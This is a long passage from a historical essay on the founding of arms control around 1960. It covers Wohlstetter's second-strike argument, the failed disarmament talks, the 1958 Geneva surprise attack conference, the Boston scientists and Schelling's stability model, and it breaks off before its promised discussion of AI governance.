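# The founding of arms control as an interdisciplinary field around 1960, and what it suggests for AI governance

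## Nuclear weapons, disarmament and arms control in the late 1950s

Arms control is any cooperation between potential enemies, with or without a treaty, that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons, usually by treaty. The two overlap, but arms control can also leave the number of weapons unchanged, and sometimes increases it. Between 1957 and 1961, American physicists, economists, lawyers and political scientists worked out this distinction and built a field of study on it. By the end of that period, the field had its own concepts, a handbook, a summer study, several books and a US government agency. Their experience is relevant to AI governance, where technical and political questions are again hard to separate.

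The field of arms control grew out of two problems in the 1950s. New weapons had made a surprise attack seem conceivable, and ten years of disarmament talks had produced no agreement.

### Hydrogen bombs, missiles and the loss of warning

The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed a year later. In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the mathematician Donald Brennan explained that by 1960 both countries had weapons roughly a thousand times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. One such weapon could flatten a wooden house twelve miles away, and its fallout could kill unprotected people across several thousand square miles. Brennan cited an estimate prepared for congressional hearings in 1959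 that an attack with 263 bombs would kill 50 million Americans and seriously injure another 20 million.

The fear of surprise attack came from the vulnerability of American bombers and the speed of missiles, as well as from the destructive power of the weapons. American retaliation depended on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, which were based at a limited number of airfields, so one large bomb could destroy a whole squadron. A line of radars across the Arctic might give the Americans hours of warning of Soviet bombers, but a ballistic missile could cross between continents in about half an hour. As late as 1956, the British physicist Patrick Blackett thought it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb could be made small enough for such a missile. By 1958 it was common knowledge that missiles would carry hydrogen bombs, and Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, had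 shown what Soviet rockets could lift.

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that American bombers were vulnerable to attack on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that served mainly the US Air Force. He estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost perhaps $16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he still gave the attacker a cost advantage of about ten to one. The public record showed that the bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, although many people believed that a third of them were always in the air. Wohlstetter expected the Soviet Union to become capable of an "essentially warningless attack" in the 1960s.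 He and others overestimated how fast that would happen. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. But the weakness he described in the American force was real, and it did not depend on the exact number of Soviet missiles.

### First strike and second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Most writers in the mid-1950s thought that two countries with hydrogen bombs deterred each other more or less automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere argued that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be folly.

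Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would almost certainly never leave the ground, since ten thousand missiles would allow a thousand for each bomber. Even with the bombers in strong shelters at ten separate sites, he put the chance that any one of them would survive at about one in a million. A thousand independent shots would reduce a bomber's chance of survival to about that level even if each missile had only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target.

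Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would survive an attack. In strategists' terms, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A country has a secure second strike when it has protected its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate after a first strike.

Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and one launches a surprise attack on the other's missiles. Five might survive if they stand in the open, and 60 if they are in concrete silos or submarines. The number of missiles before the attack is the same in both cases, but the attacker would face far more retaliation in the second. By a rough estimate in Wohlstetter's paper, five half-megaton weapons that missed by two miles on average might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 that had no shelters. If every surviving missile got through, 5 missiles would kill about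 450,000 people in one such city, and 60 would kill about 5.4 million in twelve.

Whether either number is "unacceptable" is a political judgement. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. A government that feared defeat or an attack on itself might accept heavy losses. Surviving an attack was also only one of six requirements he listed for a retaliatory force. The force had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and after the attack someone had to decide to retaliate and transmit the order. The weapons then had to reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that might have shelters.

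The worst case is when both countries have exposed missiles. Each can then hope to save itself only by firing first, which Wohlstetter compared to a gun duel in a Western. A false alarm becomes dangerous, because a government that waits to check it may lose nearly everything it has. A government that expects sixty of its missiles to survive can wait. Stability, in what became the usual sense, is the tendency of mutual deterrence to survive crises, accidents and false alarms. The economist Thomas Schelling gave it a mathematical form, while the engineer Jerome Wiesner used the word differently. If stability is the aim, each side has reason to want the *other* side's missiles to be safe from attack, which struck newcomers as perverse.

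### Why the disarmament talks stalled

When talks on nuclear disarmament began in June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own every uranium mine, refinery and reactor in the world. The Soviet Union wanted a simple treaty outlawing atomic weapons, with very little inspection. In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, the political scientist Joseph Nogee (1960) attributed the Soviet refusal to fears that Baruch's plan would preserve the American atomic monopoly and that a board with a permanent Western majority would control Soviet industry. By May 1948 the United Nations commission in charge of the talks had reported an impasse.

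Advances in technology then made the plan outdated. Inspectors could in principle watch mines and factories, but they had no way to find bombs that a country had already made and hidden. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the only power with plutonium could dominate the world with an amount that would probably not fill the box on the table in front of him. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union publicly admitted that no known method could uncover a secret store of nuclear weapons.

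The Soviet Union made this admission in its most serious offer to date. Its delegates accepted Western troop ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. They also accepted an Anglo-French timetable that would have banned the use of nuclear weapons once countries had made three quarters of these cuts, and eliminated the weapons once the cuts were complete. In July President Eisenhower answered with "open skies", a plan for the two powers to exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. On 6 September the United States placed a reservation on every disarmament position it had taken before that summer. In explaining this change, Nogee put more weight on the hidden stockpiles, which had made the older inspection plans obsolete, than on the less charitable explanation that the Americans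 withdrew their terms because the Russians had begun to accept them. The Soviet admission supports his view.

Even where inspection could work, it was an unequal bargain. Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, explained in Daedalus that the Soviet government could learn much of what it wanted about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings. The United States had no such sources on Soviet forces, so it needed far more intrusive inspection. Soviet leaders regarded secrecy as a military asset, so for them opening the country was a sacrifice on top of any cut in weapons. They complained that the West wanted "control without disarmament", meaning intelligence about Soviet forces with no reduction in return. The Americans replied that a disarmament agreement without inspection would bind only the side that honored it.

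Nogee observed that governments wanted inspection because they did not trust each other, yet none would admit inspectors without a good deal of trust. The last long round of five-power talks, from March to September 1957, produced agreement on little besides a first ceiling of 2.5 million troops for each of the two largest powers. The West would go lower only if political disputes were settled first, and it would stop nuclear tests for good only if both sides also stopped producing the material for bombs. Both sides also used their proposals for propaganda. Nogee found that each side's packages regularly contained a "joker", a clause that the other side was bound to reject, so that the proposer could blame it for opposing disarmament. In the plans for "general and complete disarmament" that followed, each side arranged the steps in an order that it knew the other would refuse (Arms Control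 Wonk, 2019).

A deeper difficulty was that hidden weapons matter more as declared forces shrink. In the earlier example of countries with 100 missiles each, if every missile has a 40 per cent chance of destroying one of the enemy's, 60 survive a first strike. If the attacker has secretly kept 20 extra missiles and fires those too, about 55 survive. If a treaty cuts both sides to 10 missiles each, an attack by a country that has complied leaves 6, but an attack by one that has hidden 20 more and fires all 30 leaves only about 2. If both sides are meant to have none, a country that hid some has the only missiles in the world. Wohlstetter concluded that abolition, the most attractive goal, was also the hardest to inspect.

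### From abolishing the weapons to living with them

These two lines of thought led to the change of aim. In 1945 the Western powers had asked the United Nations to eliminate atomic weapons. When that failed, the journalist William Frye wrote in Daedalus, they accepted that a few countries would have such weapons and tried to make the world as safe as possible despite them. *The evolution of disarmament and arms control thought, 1945-1963*, a University of Virginia dissertation, gives further causes of the change, including the end of the American monopoly, the hydrogen bomb, the limited war in Korea and the fear of surprise attack. Jennifer Sims, who studied the arms control thought of the period, notes that only a few civilian strategists took an interest before 1950, and that the influential ideas came from a small circle with access to government secrets.

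Several definitions of arms control appeared around 1960. Bowie's covered any agreement among powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability. Brennan's was wider and covered any cooperative approach to armament policy as a whole, even if the cooperation was tacit or grudging. His examples included the new agreement to keep Antarctica free of weapons, the undefended border between the United States and Canada, and the fact that armies had not used gas against each other in the Second World War. He also allowed for increases in some weapons where these made both sides safer. Two rivals would be practising arms control in his sense if each moved its missiles from open ground into submarines and accepted that the other should do the same, even if neither scrapped anything. Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, stated the new aim most bluntly. He wrote that the task was to determine "not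 how to eliminate retaliatory forces but how to maintain an equilibrium", in a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints. The wording that lasted came from Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin in 1961.

The word "disarmament" stayed in use, which has confused readers ever since. The United Nations uses "disarmament" for everything from small confidence-building steps to total abolition, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Soviet diplomats had suspected since the 1920s that Western talk of "arms limitation" was a way to avoid disarming. Western diplomats adopted "arms control" partly because it sounded more neutral, according to another encyclopedia article, *Arms Control*.

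According to the dissertation, advocates of disarmament saw arms control as a conservative scheme whose only purpose was to perpetuate mutual nuclear deterrence. Philip Noel-Baker, the British politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959, held that the goal should be to end war. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued in Daedalus that negotiations could not get past mutual suspicion if each side made concessions only in return for guaranteed concessions from the other. He proposed that the United States take limited steps on its own, such as stopping tests or leaving a military base, in the expectation that the Soviet Union would reciprocate.

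Their suspicion had some basis in what the strategists were writing. Wohlstetter conceded that measures to protect a force against surprise, such as higher alert and wider dispersal, also raise the risk of accidental war. The theory of the second strike also did not lead everyone to restraint. In February 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* used Wohlstetter's argument to conclude that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal".

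Brennan replied to Noel-Baker that nobody knew how to bring about the change in national outlook needed to end war, and that avoiding a major nuclear war in the meantime was worth a great deal. Their dispute reflected a deeper disagreement about why wars happen. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), people who blame groups that profit from arms want disarmament, those who blame especially dangerous weapons want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want an advantage over them. Scholars have never agreed on the causes of war, so the choice among these three goals remains open. The arms controllers had the stronger case on the narrower question of what two hostile governments could safely sign in 1960, because the disarmers had no solution to the problem of hidden stockpiles. But the disarmers were right that the new approach would leave the weapons in place.

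### The institutions

The people who made these arguments kept meeting in the same few places:

- RAND, Wohlstetter's employer, brought economists and mathematicians into the study of nuclear war.
- The President's Science Advisory Committee gave Eisenhower scientific advice from inside the White House after Sputnik; Wiesner was a member.
- The Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where they began in July 1957, let scientists from the West and the Soviet bloc discuss nuclear dangers in private.
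- The American Academy of Arts and Sciences ("the Academy"), a learned society in the Boston area, published Daedalus and had a committee on the technical problems of arms limitation.
- Harvard's Center for International Affairs had Bowie as its director and Kissinger as his associate. Its professor of economics was Schelling, formerly of RAND, as the note on the author of Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) told his readers.

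## How scientists and strategists came to work together, 1957–1960

Two groups with initially different aims created the field of arms control. Scientists around Boston wanted to end the arms race, while strategists at RAND, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to make deterrence safer. *Insiders and outsiders*, by the historian Benjamin Wilson (2014), traces the field to the mixing of these groups and describes its early form as "highly local and contingent".

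The usual explanation relies on outside events, above all the hydrogen bomb, the missile and the failure of the disarmament talks. These events explain why Americans were looking for a new approach by 1957, but not why so many of the people who supplied it worked within a few miles of each other. Wilson's account explains that better. In a talk at Stanford, *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (2014), Wilson objected that historians had mostly written about the ideas and left out the people and their surroundings.

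### The Boston group

Four members of the Boston group matter most here. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer, directed MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. Bernard Feld, a physicist at MIT, had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded in 1945. As chairman, he helped create the Pugwash conferences, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Inside Kennedy School's long fight*. Donald Brennan was a mathematician at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT ran for the armed forces.

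Several of them came to disarmament after years of military work. Wiesner wrote in Daedalus that he, like many others, had spent fifteen years trying to give the country a strong defence, and had watched the Soviet Union match every advance. Because neither country would lag behind for long, he thought each was in effect "running an arms race with itself", with its engineers working harder and harder just to keep the security it already had.

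Wiesner also knew the strategists' side of the problem. In 1957 he took part in the Gaither Panel, a committee of outside experts that reviewed American defences for President Eisenhower. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the panel warned that both countries would eventually be able to annihilate each other, and called for urgent study of the danger of misjudging whether an attack was under way. Eisenhower responded by asking the Defense Department how to make the Strategic Air Command's bombers less vulnerable, a question Wohlstetter was also working on at RAND. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that Schelling later recalled the Gaither report and the 1958 surprise attack conference when he explained how he had been "brought up on" the stability of mutual deterrence.

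### Preparing for the surprise attack conference

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed on a technical system for detecting nuclear tests. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union might also negotiate seriously about surprise attack. On 3 July he asked James Killian, the president of MIT and then Eisenhower's science adviser, for a preliminary study. Dulles pointed out in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian* that none of the government's earlier studies had taken missiles into account. After two days of discussion with colleagues, Killian warned him in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that surprise attack was a problem of a wholly different kind and size.

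*Letter From Kistiakowsky to Killian* records that on 14 July Eisenhower ordered a fuller study by a small working group, which was to draw on the work of Killian's scientists. George Kistiakowsky, the Harvard chemist who had led the work on explosives for the first plutonium bomb, chaired the group, which had a month to complete the study. Its other members included the MIT physicist Jerrold Zacharias, General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded the Strategic Air Command for most of the previous decade, and Richard Bissell of the CIA, who ran the U-2 spy plane programme.

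On 15 August the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) concluded that inspection alone could do little against a massive nuclear attack. Missiles left less time for warning, and an enemy armed with them would give fewer clear signs of preparing to strike. The group therefore thought an agreement should aim more to make an attack unrewarding than to lengthen the warning. Limits on the number of missiles might achieve this, but only with unrestricted ground and air inspection. Even with such limits, each country would have to protect its retaliatory forces. This was essentially Wohlstetter's argument about the second strike, which two Boston scientists and an Air Force general had now endorsed.

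The group did see some uses for inspection. If a nuclear weapon exploded and nobody knew where it had come from, a government with inspectors in the other country would be less likely to assume an attack had begun and launch all its weapons. But an agreement could also create a false sense of security, which might lead to lax inspection and weaker defences. The scientists who advised the group had not had time to study the control of warheads, naval forces or the position of allies on either side. These were large gaps, and the talks were due to open in October.

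Officials then disagreed about what the American team could discuss. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted it to discuss only inspection. They argued that limits on the number, location or readiness of forces belonged to disarmament, which was not on the agenda. The State Department thought the talks would be useless without those subjects. *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958) records the reasons officers gave in private. They said the United States relied on a few types of weapon, chiefly bombers and missiles, to offset more varied Soviet forces, so limits on those types would hurt it more. They also said that propaganda and public opinion might push the government into a bad agreement, and that Congress might then cut the military budget.

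Officers were also unconvinced by assurances that the talks were only technical, because they had heard the same before the talks on detecting nuclear tests. American policy then was to stop testing only as part of a wider programme, with inspection in place and controls on bomb material. After the experts in Geneva succeeded, the government came under such pressure that it agreed to suspend tests with no inspection system in operation. Because the officers had seen technical talks change policy, they wanted a narrow technical agenda.

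The Chiefs largely got their way, and the delegation's instructions kept it to technical and military matters. Preparations were still incomplete that autumn, and one official told Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, that he doubted the Americans would be ready by 1 November. They had not fully settled their own position or agreed on one with the British and French, according to a declassified note published by the human rights organisation ICAAD.

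### Geneva, November and December 1958

The conference on surprise attack opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958, with experts from five Western countries (the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy) and five Eastern ones (the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania). William Foster, a businessman and former deputy secretary of defense who had helped direct the Gaither Panel, led the American team. Kistiakowsky was a delegate, and Wiesner was staff director. The staff included many military officers and worked in specialised groups. The CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959) shows that the missile group sent Wiesner comments on a "surprise attack exercise" in mid-December.

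The Soviet Union sent a senior diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, to lead its experts. According to a Moscow broadcast transcribed by the CIA (1958), he told the conference that reliable safeguards would require a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the destruction of existing stocks, the closing of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. The Western experts had come to discuss inspection methods and presented papers on them.

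The Soviet delegation proposed some inspection, in a zone reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line that divided Europe. Inspectors there could have seen tank armies gathering in Germany or Poland, but not the missile bases deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet experts considered long-range missiles outside the scope of the conference and held that any major surprise attack would first require a concentration of ground forces. Two retired American generals who later heard about this argument doubted that Soviet leaders believed it and suspected it was meant to keep inspectors away from the missiles.

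Foster found a military reason for the Soviet position. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, he told Dulles in January 1959 that hiding missile bases protected them as much as hardening them would. The earlier example, in which only five of 100 missiles in the open survive, assumes that the attacker knows where they all are. If the attacker doesn't know, most of them are safe. Inspection without limits on forces would reveal the locations to the enemy and leave the missiles as exposed as in the example. Soviet complaints about "control without disarmament" therefore made sense even if Soviet leaders had no plan to attack anyone. The American team's instructions kept it from offering limits in return for inspection.

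Kistiakowsky had developed a similar worry about American forces. While his delegation presented papers on the value of inspection, he was privately losing faith in it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he told Eisenhower afterwards that inspectors would learn where American striking forces were, how ready they were and how well they were protected. He added that if the system then failed to warn of an attack, it would have helped the attacker. So the chief scientist on the American side thought inspection alone might be dangerous, for much the same reason the Soviet side did, but neither could usefully say so to the other.

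The experts went home in December without an agreement, and the talks never resumed.

### What the participants concluded

The Americans who had been at Geneva agreed that going back with the same instructions would be useless. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that both the scientists and the officers now saw combining inspection with limits on weapons as the only fruitful approach. He reasoned that an inspector who must warn of a missile attack has minutes at most, while one who must check that a country has no more than an agreed number of missiles can take weeks. He suggested ceilings on the number of missiles, bombers in the air at once and missile submarines at sea. The submarines mattered especially because nobody at Geneva had found a way to monitor them.

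Foster also wanted broader talks, although he conceded that the Soviet Union might only be trying to keep the West talking while its strength grew. Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, doubted this was the right time for them. The Soviet Union had begun to press the West over Berlin, and Lovett was meeting European businessmen who sympathised with the Rapacki Plan, a Polish proposal to remove nuclear weapons from Central Europe. Talks about limits on forces would quickly become talks about Germany. His objection shows why a government might prefer to call a subject technical even when its experts thought the label was wrong.

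The President's Science Advisory Committee, to which both Wiesner and Kistiakowsky belonged, drew the lesson most fully. In a memorandum that Killian, in *Letter From Killian to Herter*, forwarded to the State Department in the spring of 1959, its members wrote that the purposes of any agreement were political, so military, technical and political questions had to be studied together. They thought that a single department would give a slanted answer. They also listed technical problems that nobody had solved:

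- Messages from inspectors had to arrive within minutes, and the people who received them had to be sure that they were genuine.
- False alarms could raise tension, the opposite of what inspection was for.
- Inspectors needed enough access to find violations, but neither country would let them go everywhere.
- Comprehensive inspection seemed to need tens of thousands of people.

For the last problem the committee proposed random sampling, which factories already used to check their products. Suppose a country has hidden missiles at 20 of 1,000 possible sites. Inspectors who visit 100 sites chosen at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. This takes a tenth of the work of visiting every site, and the country can't know in advance which sites are safe. But the method works well only if the country hides its missiles in several places. If all of them are at one site,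 the chance falls to 10 per cent.

The committee's hardest problem was to design an inspection system that would protect each side's retaliatory forces even if the warning failed, and so make peace more stable through mutual deterrence. The scientists had started by asking how to watch for an attack, and had come to ask, as the strategists did, which forces would survive one.

The committee blamed part of the trouble at Geneva on assembling a new study group for each conference. The Soviets saw the weak points in American proposals at once, which led Kistiakowsky to believe that a strong Soviet team had worked on disarmament since the end of the Second World War. The committee wanted a permanent organisation outside any single department, with a full-time director and contracts with institutions such as RAND, Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard's Russian Research Center. It also suggested conferences,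 perhaps lasting a whole academic summer, where officials and outsiders would combine the results. Eisenhower agreed that the subject needed sustained study.

Better preparation would probably not have produced an agreement in 1958, because the Soviet delegates refused to discuss inspection without limits on weapons, and the American team had no authority to discuss limits. More study could have shown the Americans beforehand that this would happen, but the working group had already told them in August that the talks were unlikely to deal effectively with surprise attack unless they went beyond inspection.

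### The Boston seminars and the Academy's committee

From about 1958, groups of scientists and social scientists in the Boston area held seminars on arms limitation. Wiesner wrote in 1960 that the lack of published material had badly handicapped them. He thought little had been published because very few people had worked on the subject. Most people assumed that the important work was secret, but Wiesner said that even the classified literature contained little. He also argued that secrecy could hardly explain the gap, since military information of all kinds leaked into technical journals, newspaper columns and even the Congressional Record.

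The surprise attack study supports his view. Kistiakowsky's group had access to top secret material and could question generals and intelligence officials, yet it still had to list basic questions that nobody had examined. Even with full security clearances, a seminar would have had little more to read on how an agreement might work.

Secrecy did limit what outsiders knew about Soviet forces. In a 1986 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Wiesner recalled that U-2 flights had gradually shown that the Soviet Union was not deploying the missiles Americans feared, and that only a few people close to the president and the CIA knew this. He was one of them by the 1960 election campaign, but felt unable to tell John F. Kennedy's team, which was campaigning on a "missile gap". Someone who relied on public sources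 could therefore reason well about first and second strikes and still be badly wrong about how soon the Soviet Union could launch one.

The Academy had a Committee on the Technical Problems of Arms Limitation, which could commission some of the missing research. John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, chaired it, and Feld chaired its operating committee. One of its studies dealt with the "Nth country problem", the question of which countries might build nuclear weapons next. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had them, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

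*The Nth country problem and arms control* (Davidon, Kalkstein and Hohenemser, 1960) examined the technical side of the question. The National Planning Association, a private research organisation in Washington, published the study with a statement by its committee on arms control.

The prospect of more nuclear powers gave the two largest ones a reason to hurry. *Arms Control in a Cold War*, a 1961 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine that cited the study, said that new nuclear powers might restrain the United States and the Soviet Union but would more likely increase instability. More people would handle the weapons, more disputes would carry a nuclear threat, and more governments would have to agree to any treaty. The number of possible disputes grows faster than the number of countries, since two nuclear powers form one pair of possible enemies, ten form 45 and twenty form 190.

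By 1970 only China and, in secret, Israel had joined the four countries that had the bomb in 1960. A country that can build a bomb may have good political reasons not to. Physicists and chemists could count reactors and trained people, but they needed political scientists to predict which governments would go ahead.

### Money and government ties

The seminars and the Academy's committee were private, but many participants also worked for the government. Wiesner advised the president while taking part in the Boston discussions, and Brennan worked mainly for a military laboratory. Wiesner wrote that nearly all the contributors to the 1960 issue of Daedalus had been closely involved with the government's military or political work during the previous decade, and he offered this as a reason to trust them.

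Scientists and strategists came together most visibly at a closed conference at the Academy's house in May 1960, where contributors to the Daedalus issue discussed their drafts with about forty other people. The Johnson Foundation, a private foundation in Racine, Wisconsin, paid for both the conference and the issue. The guests included Wohlstetter and Fred Iklé of RAND, Harold Brown of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, and Herbert Scoville of the CIA.

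These ties gave the group knowledge and a hearing in Washington that ordinary disarmament campaigners lacked. They also gave its members a stake in the institutions they proposed to restrain. Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) reports Wilson's argument that the members ended up protecting those institutions.

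## Two meanings of stability: Schelling's model and Wiesner's feedback system

By 1960 both the strategists and the Boston scientists were calling for "stability". The strategists usually meant a balance in which neither country could gain by striking first. Wiesner wanted to stabilise the arms race itself, through agreements that would reduce forces over several years. The two aims can conflict, because a country can make its retaliation more certain by building more missiles.

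### The burglar and the first model

"The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a RAND paper from April 1958 that Schelling (1960) reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot first because he fears the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling asked whether the same thing could happen between two rational governments, with a small fear on each side growing until one of them attacked.

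Schelling's first attempt used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. He assigned each government a value of 1 for peace and 0 for a war that both started at once. A government that launched a surprise attack got 0.5, and its victim got −0.5. Each government therefore preferred peace even to a war it would win. But he assumed that each might attack anyway, through irrationality or accident, and that both knew how likely this was.

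P is the probability that the other government will attack, and h, here 0.5, is the value of a successful surprise attack. A government that attacks gets h if the other was going to wait, and nothing if the other was going to attack too. A government that waits gets 1 if the other also waits, and loses h if the other attacks. Waiting is better as long as P is below 1 − h, or 50 per cent. If each government has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, a plan by both to wait is worth 0.64 to each, and a government that attacked instead would get only 0.4. If that chance is 80 per cent, the plan to wait is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack.

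Schelling did not find the spiral he was looking for. Below the threshold, fear of the other side added nothing to the original risk, and above it war was certain. He got the same result when he let the two governments move in turn. If both know the risks, neither needs to worry about the other's fears unless one of them already has good reason to attack.

### False alarms and the multiplier

A gradual spiral occurs only if governments respond to danger by becoming somewhat more likely to attack. A nervous householder does this without meaning to, but Schelling found that governments with fallible warning systems could do it rationally. Radar operators can mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off "retaliation" against a country that has not attacked. With the same equipment, a decision rule that makes one error less common makes the other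 more common. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will ask its commanders to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will start a war by mistake.

Let R be the probability that a country's warning system recognises a real attack in time, and B the probability that the country attacks because of a false alarm. Higher R comes at the price of higher B. P is now the probability that a country attacks for any reason. For country *r*, facing country *c*, Schelling derived the best trade-off:

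dBr/dRr = Pc·h·(1 − Br) / {(1 − Pc)[1 − h(1 − Rc)] − Pc·h·(1 − Rr)}

The left side is the extra risk of false alarm that country *r* should accept for a small gain in reliability. The top of the fraction reflects the value of better warning, which grows with the chance that the other country attacks, and the bottom reflects the loss from starting a war by mistake.

Suppose h is 0.5, both warning systems are 80 per cent reliable, and *r*'s own risk of false alarm is 2 per cent. If the other country has a 4 per cent chance of attacking, one more percentage point of reliability justifies about 0.023 points of extra false-alarm risk. If that chance doubles to 8 per cent, it justifies about 0.048 points.

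So each country's B usually rises with the other's. An equilibrium is a pair of values from which neither country wants to move, given what the other is doing. It is stable if

(dBr/dBc) × (dBc/dBr) < 1

where each term is the slope of one country's response, the amount its probability rises when the other's rises by a small amount. A small shock to one country ends up multiplied by 1/(1 − the product of the slopes).

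Suppose, using invented numbers, that Br = 0.02 + 0.5Bc and Bc = 0.02 + 0.5Br. Both probabilities then settle at 0.04. If a fault in the first country's radar adds 0.01 to its probability, that probability rises to 0.05. The second country's probability rises in response from 0.04 to 0.045, which pushes the first's to 0.0525 and then the second's to 0.04625. The steps keep shrinking, and the first country's probability settles at about 0.0533, so the original shock of 0.01 has raised it by about 0.0133.

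The table shows the result of the same shock for other slopes, with the constants adjusted so that both countries always start at 0.04. At that starting point, the chance that at least one attacks by mistake is 7.8 per cent if the two risks are independent.

| Slope of each country's response | Final rise in the first country's probability | Chance that at least one attacks by mistake |
|---|---|---|
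| 0 (no response) | 0.01 | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0133 | 9.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 17.2% |
| 1.1 | keeps growing | keeps growing |

With slopes of 1.1, each round of responses is 21 per cent larger than the last, so the responses grow without limit. Stability depends only on the product of the slopes, so a calm government can make up for a nervous one. Slopes of 2 and 0.4 give a product of 0.8, which is stable, although the multiplier is 5. If the calmer government's slope rises to 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the equilibrium is unstable.

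The spiral is not inevitable even in the model. A country that becomes quicker to react also becomes harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would be worse for the attacker. Schelling noted that this could make the other country more careful.

A stable equilibrium can also be bad for both countries, since each ignores the danger that its own false alarms pose to the other. If the countries are identical, the value of the situation to each is (1 − P)², which is highest when there are no false alarms. Schelling concluded that if a surprise attack was worth less than peace, both countries would do best to agree to have no warning systems.

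He saw that such a bargain would be hard to enforce. An inspector can see a radar station but not how long a commander will wait before deciding that an attack is real. Governments might therefore have to change things the other side could observe, such as their forces' ability to launch a surprise attack. They could also spend more on warning systems, and the richer country might pay to improve its rival's.

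### The Keynesian source

In John Maynard Keynes's 1936 theory, one person's spending is another person's income. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, a new dollar of investment raises national income by 1/(1 − 0.8), or five dollars. Schelling's formula has the same form, with the product of the two slopes replacing 0.8, and he called the effect a "multiplier" too.

Wilson argues that Schelling took his method from Keynesian economics, not game theory. Wilson's research at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science centred on the history of the idea of stability, and he corresponded with Schelling about it. Schelling trained in the 1940s as a Keynesian who built models of the whole economy. In 1948 he published a graphical way of finding the level of national income, and in 1951 a textbook on the algebra of national income. On such graphs, two curves cross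 at the equilibrium, and their slopes show whether the economy would return there after a disturbance. Schelling had written in 1947 that an equilibrium unable to survive disturbances could exist only briefly.

The 1958 paper itself supports Wilson. Schelling put the game aside halfway through, though several scholars have summarised the paper as a study of a game. In his replacement model, each government observes the other's current behaviour and adjusts to it, without predicting how the other will respond in turn. Economists make the same assumption about shoppers, who take prices as given, whereas game theory assumes that players think ahead about each other's choices. Schelling called his model's assumption "parametric behavior" and wrote that the stability of the game was not a relevant concept for it.

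Game theory did return later in the paper. If the governments cannot observe each other's rules and have to guess, the same pair of probabilities is an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But the game has no adjustment over time, so it cannot yield the multiplier or the condition on the slopes.

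Another possible source is Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who had modelled arms races with a pair of equations. In his model each country arms faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly when its own burden is heavy. Two lines cross at the equilibrium, and their slopes again decide whether it is stable. The mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport described this work in a long 1957 article, which Schelling called "magnificent" in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Wilson points out that Schelling did not need to learn the method there, because he had been using it in economics for a decade. That seems right, though Rapoport's article may have encouraged him to apply the method to war.

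### How stability came to mean a secure second strike

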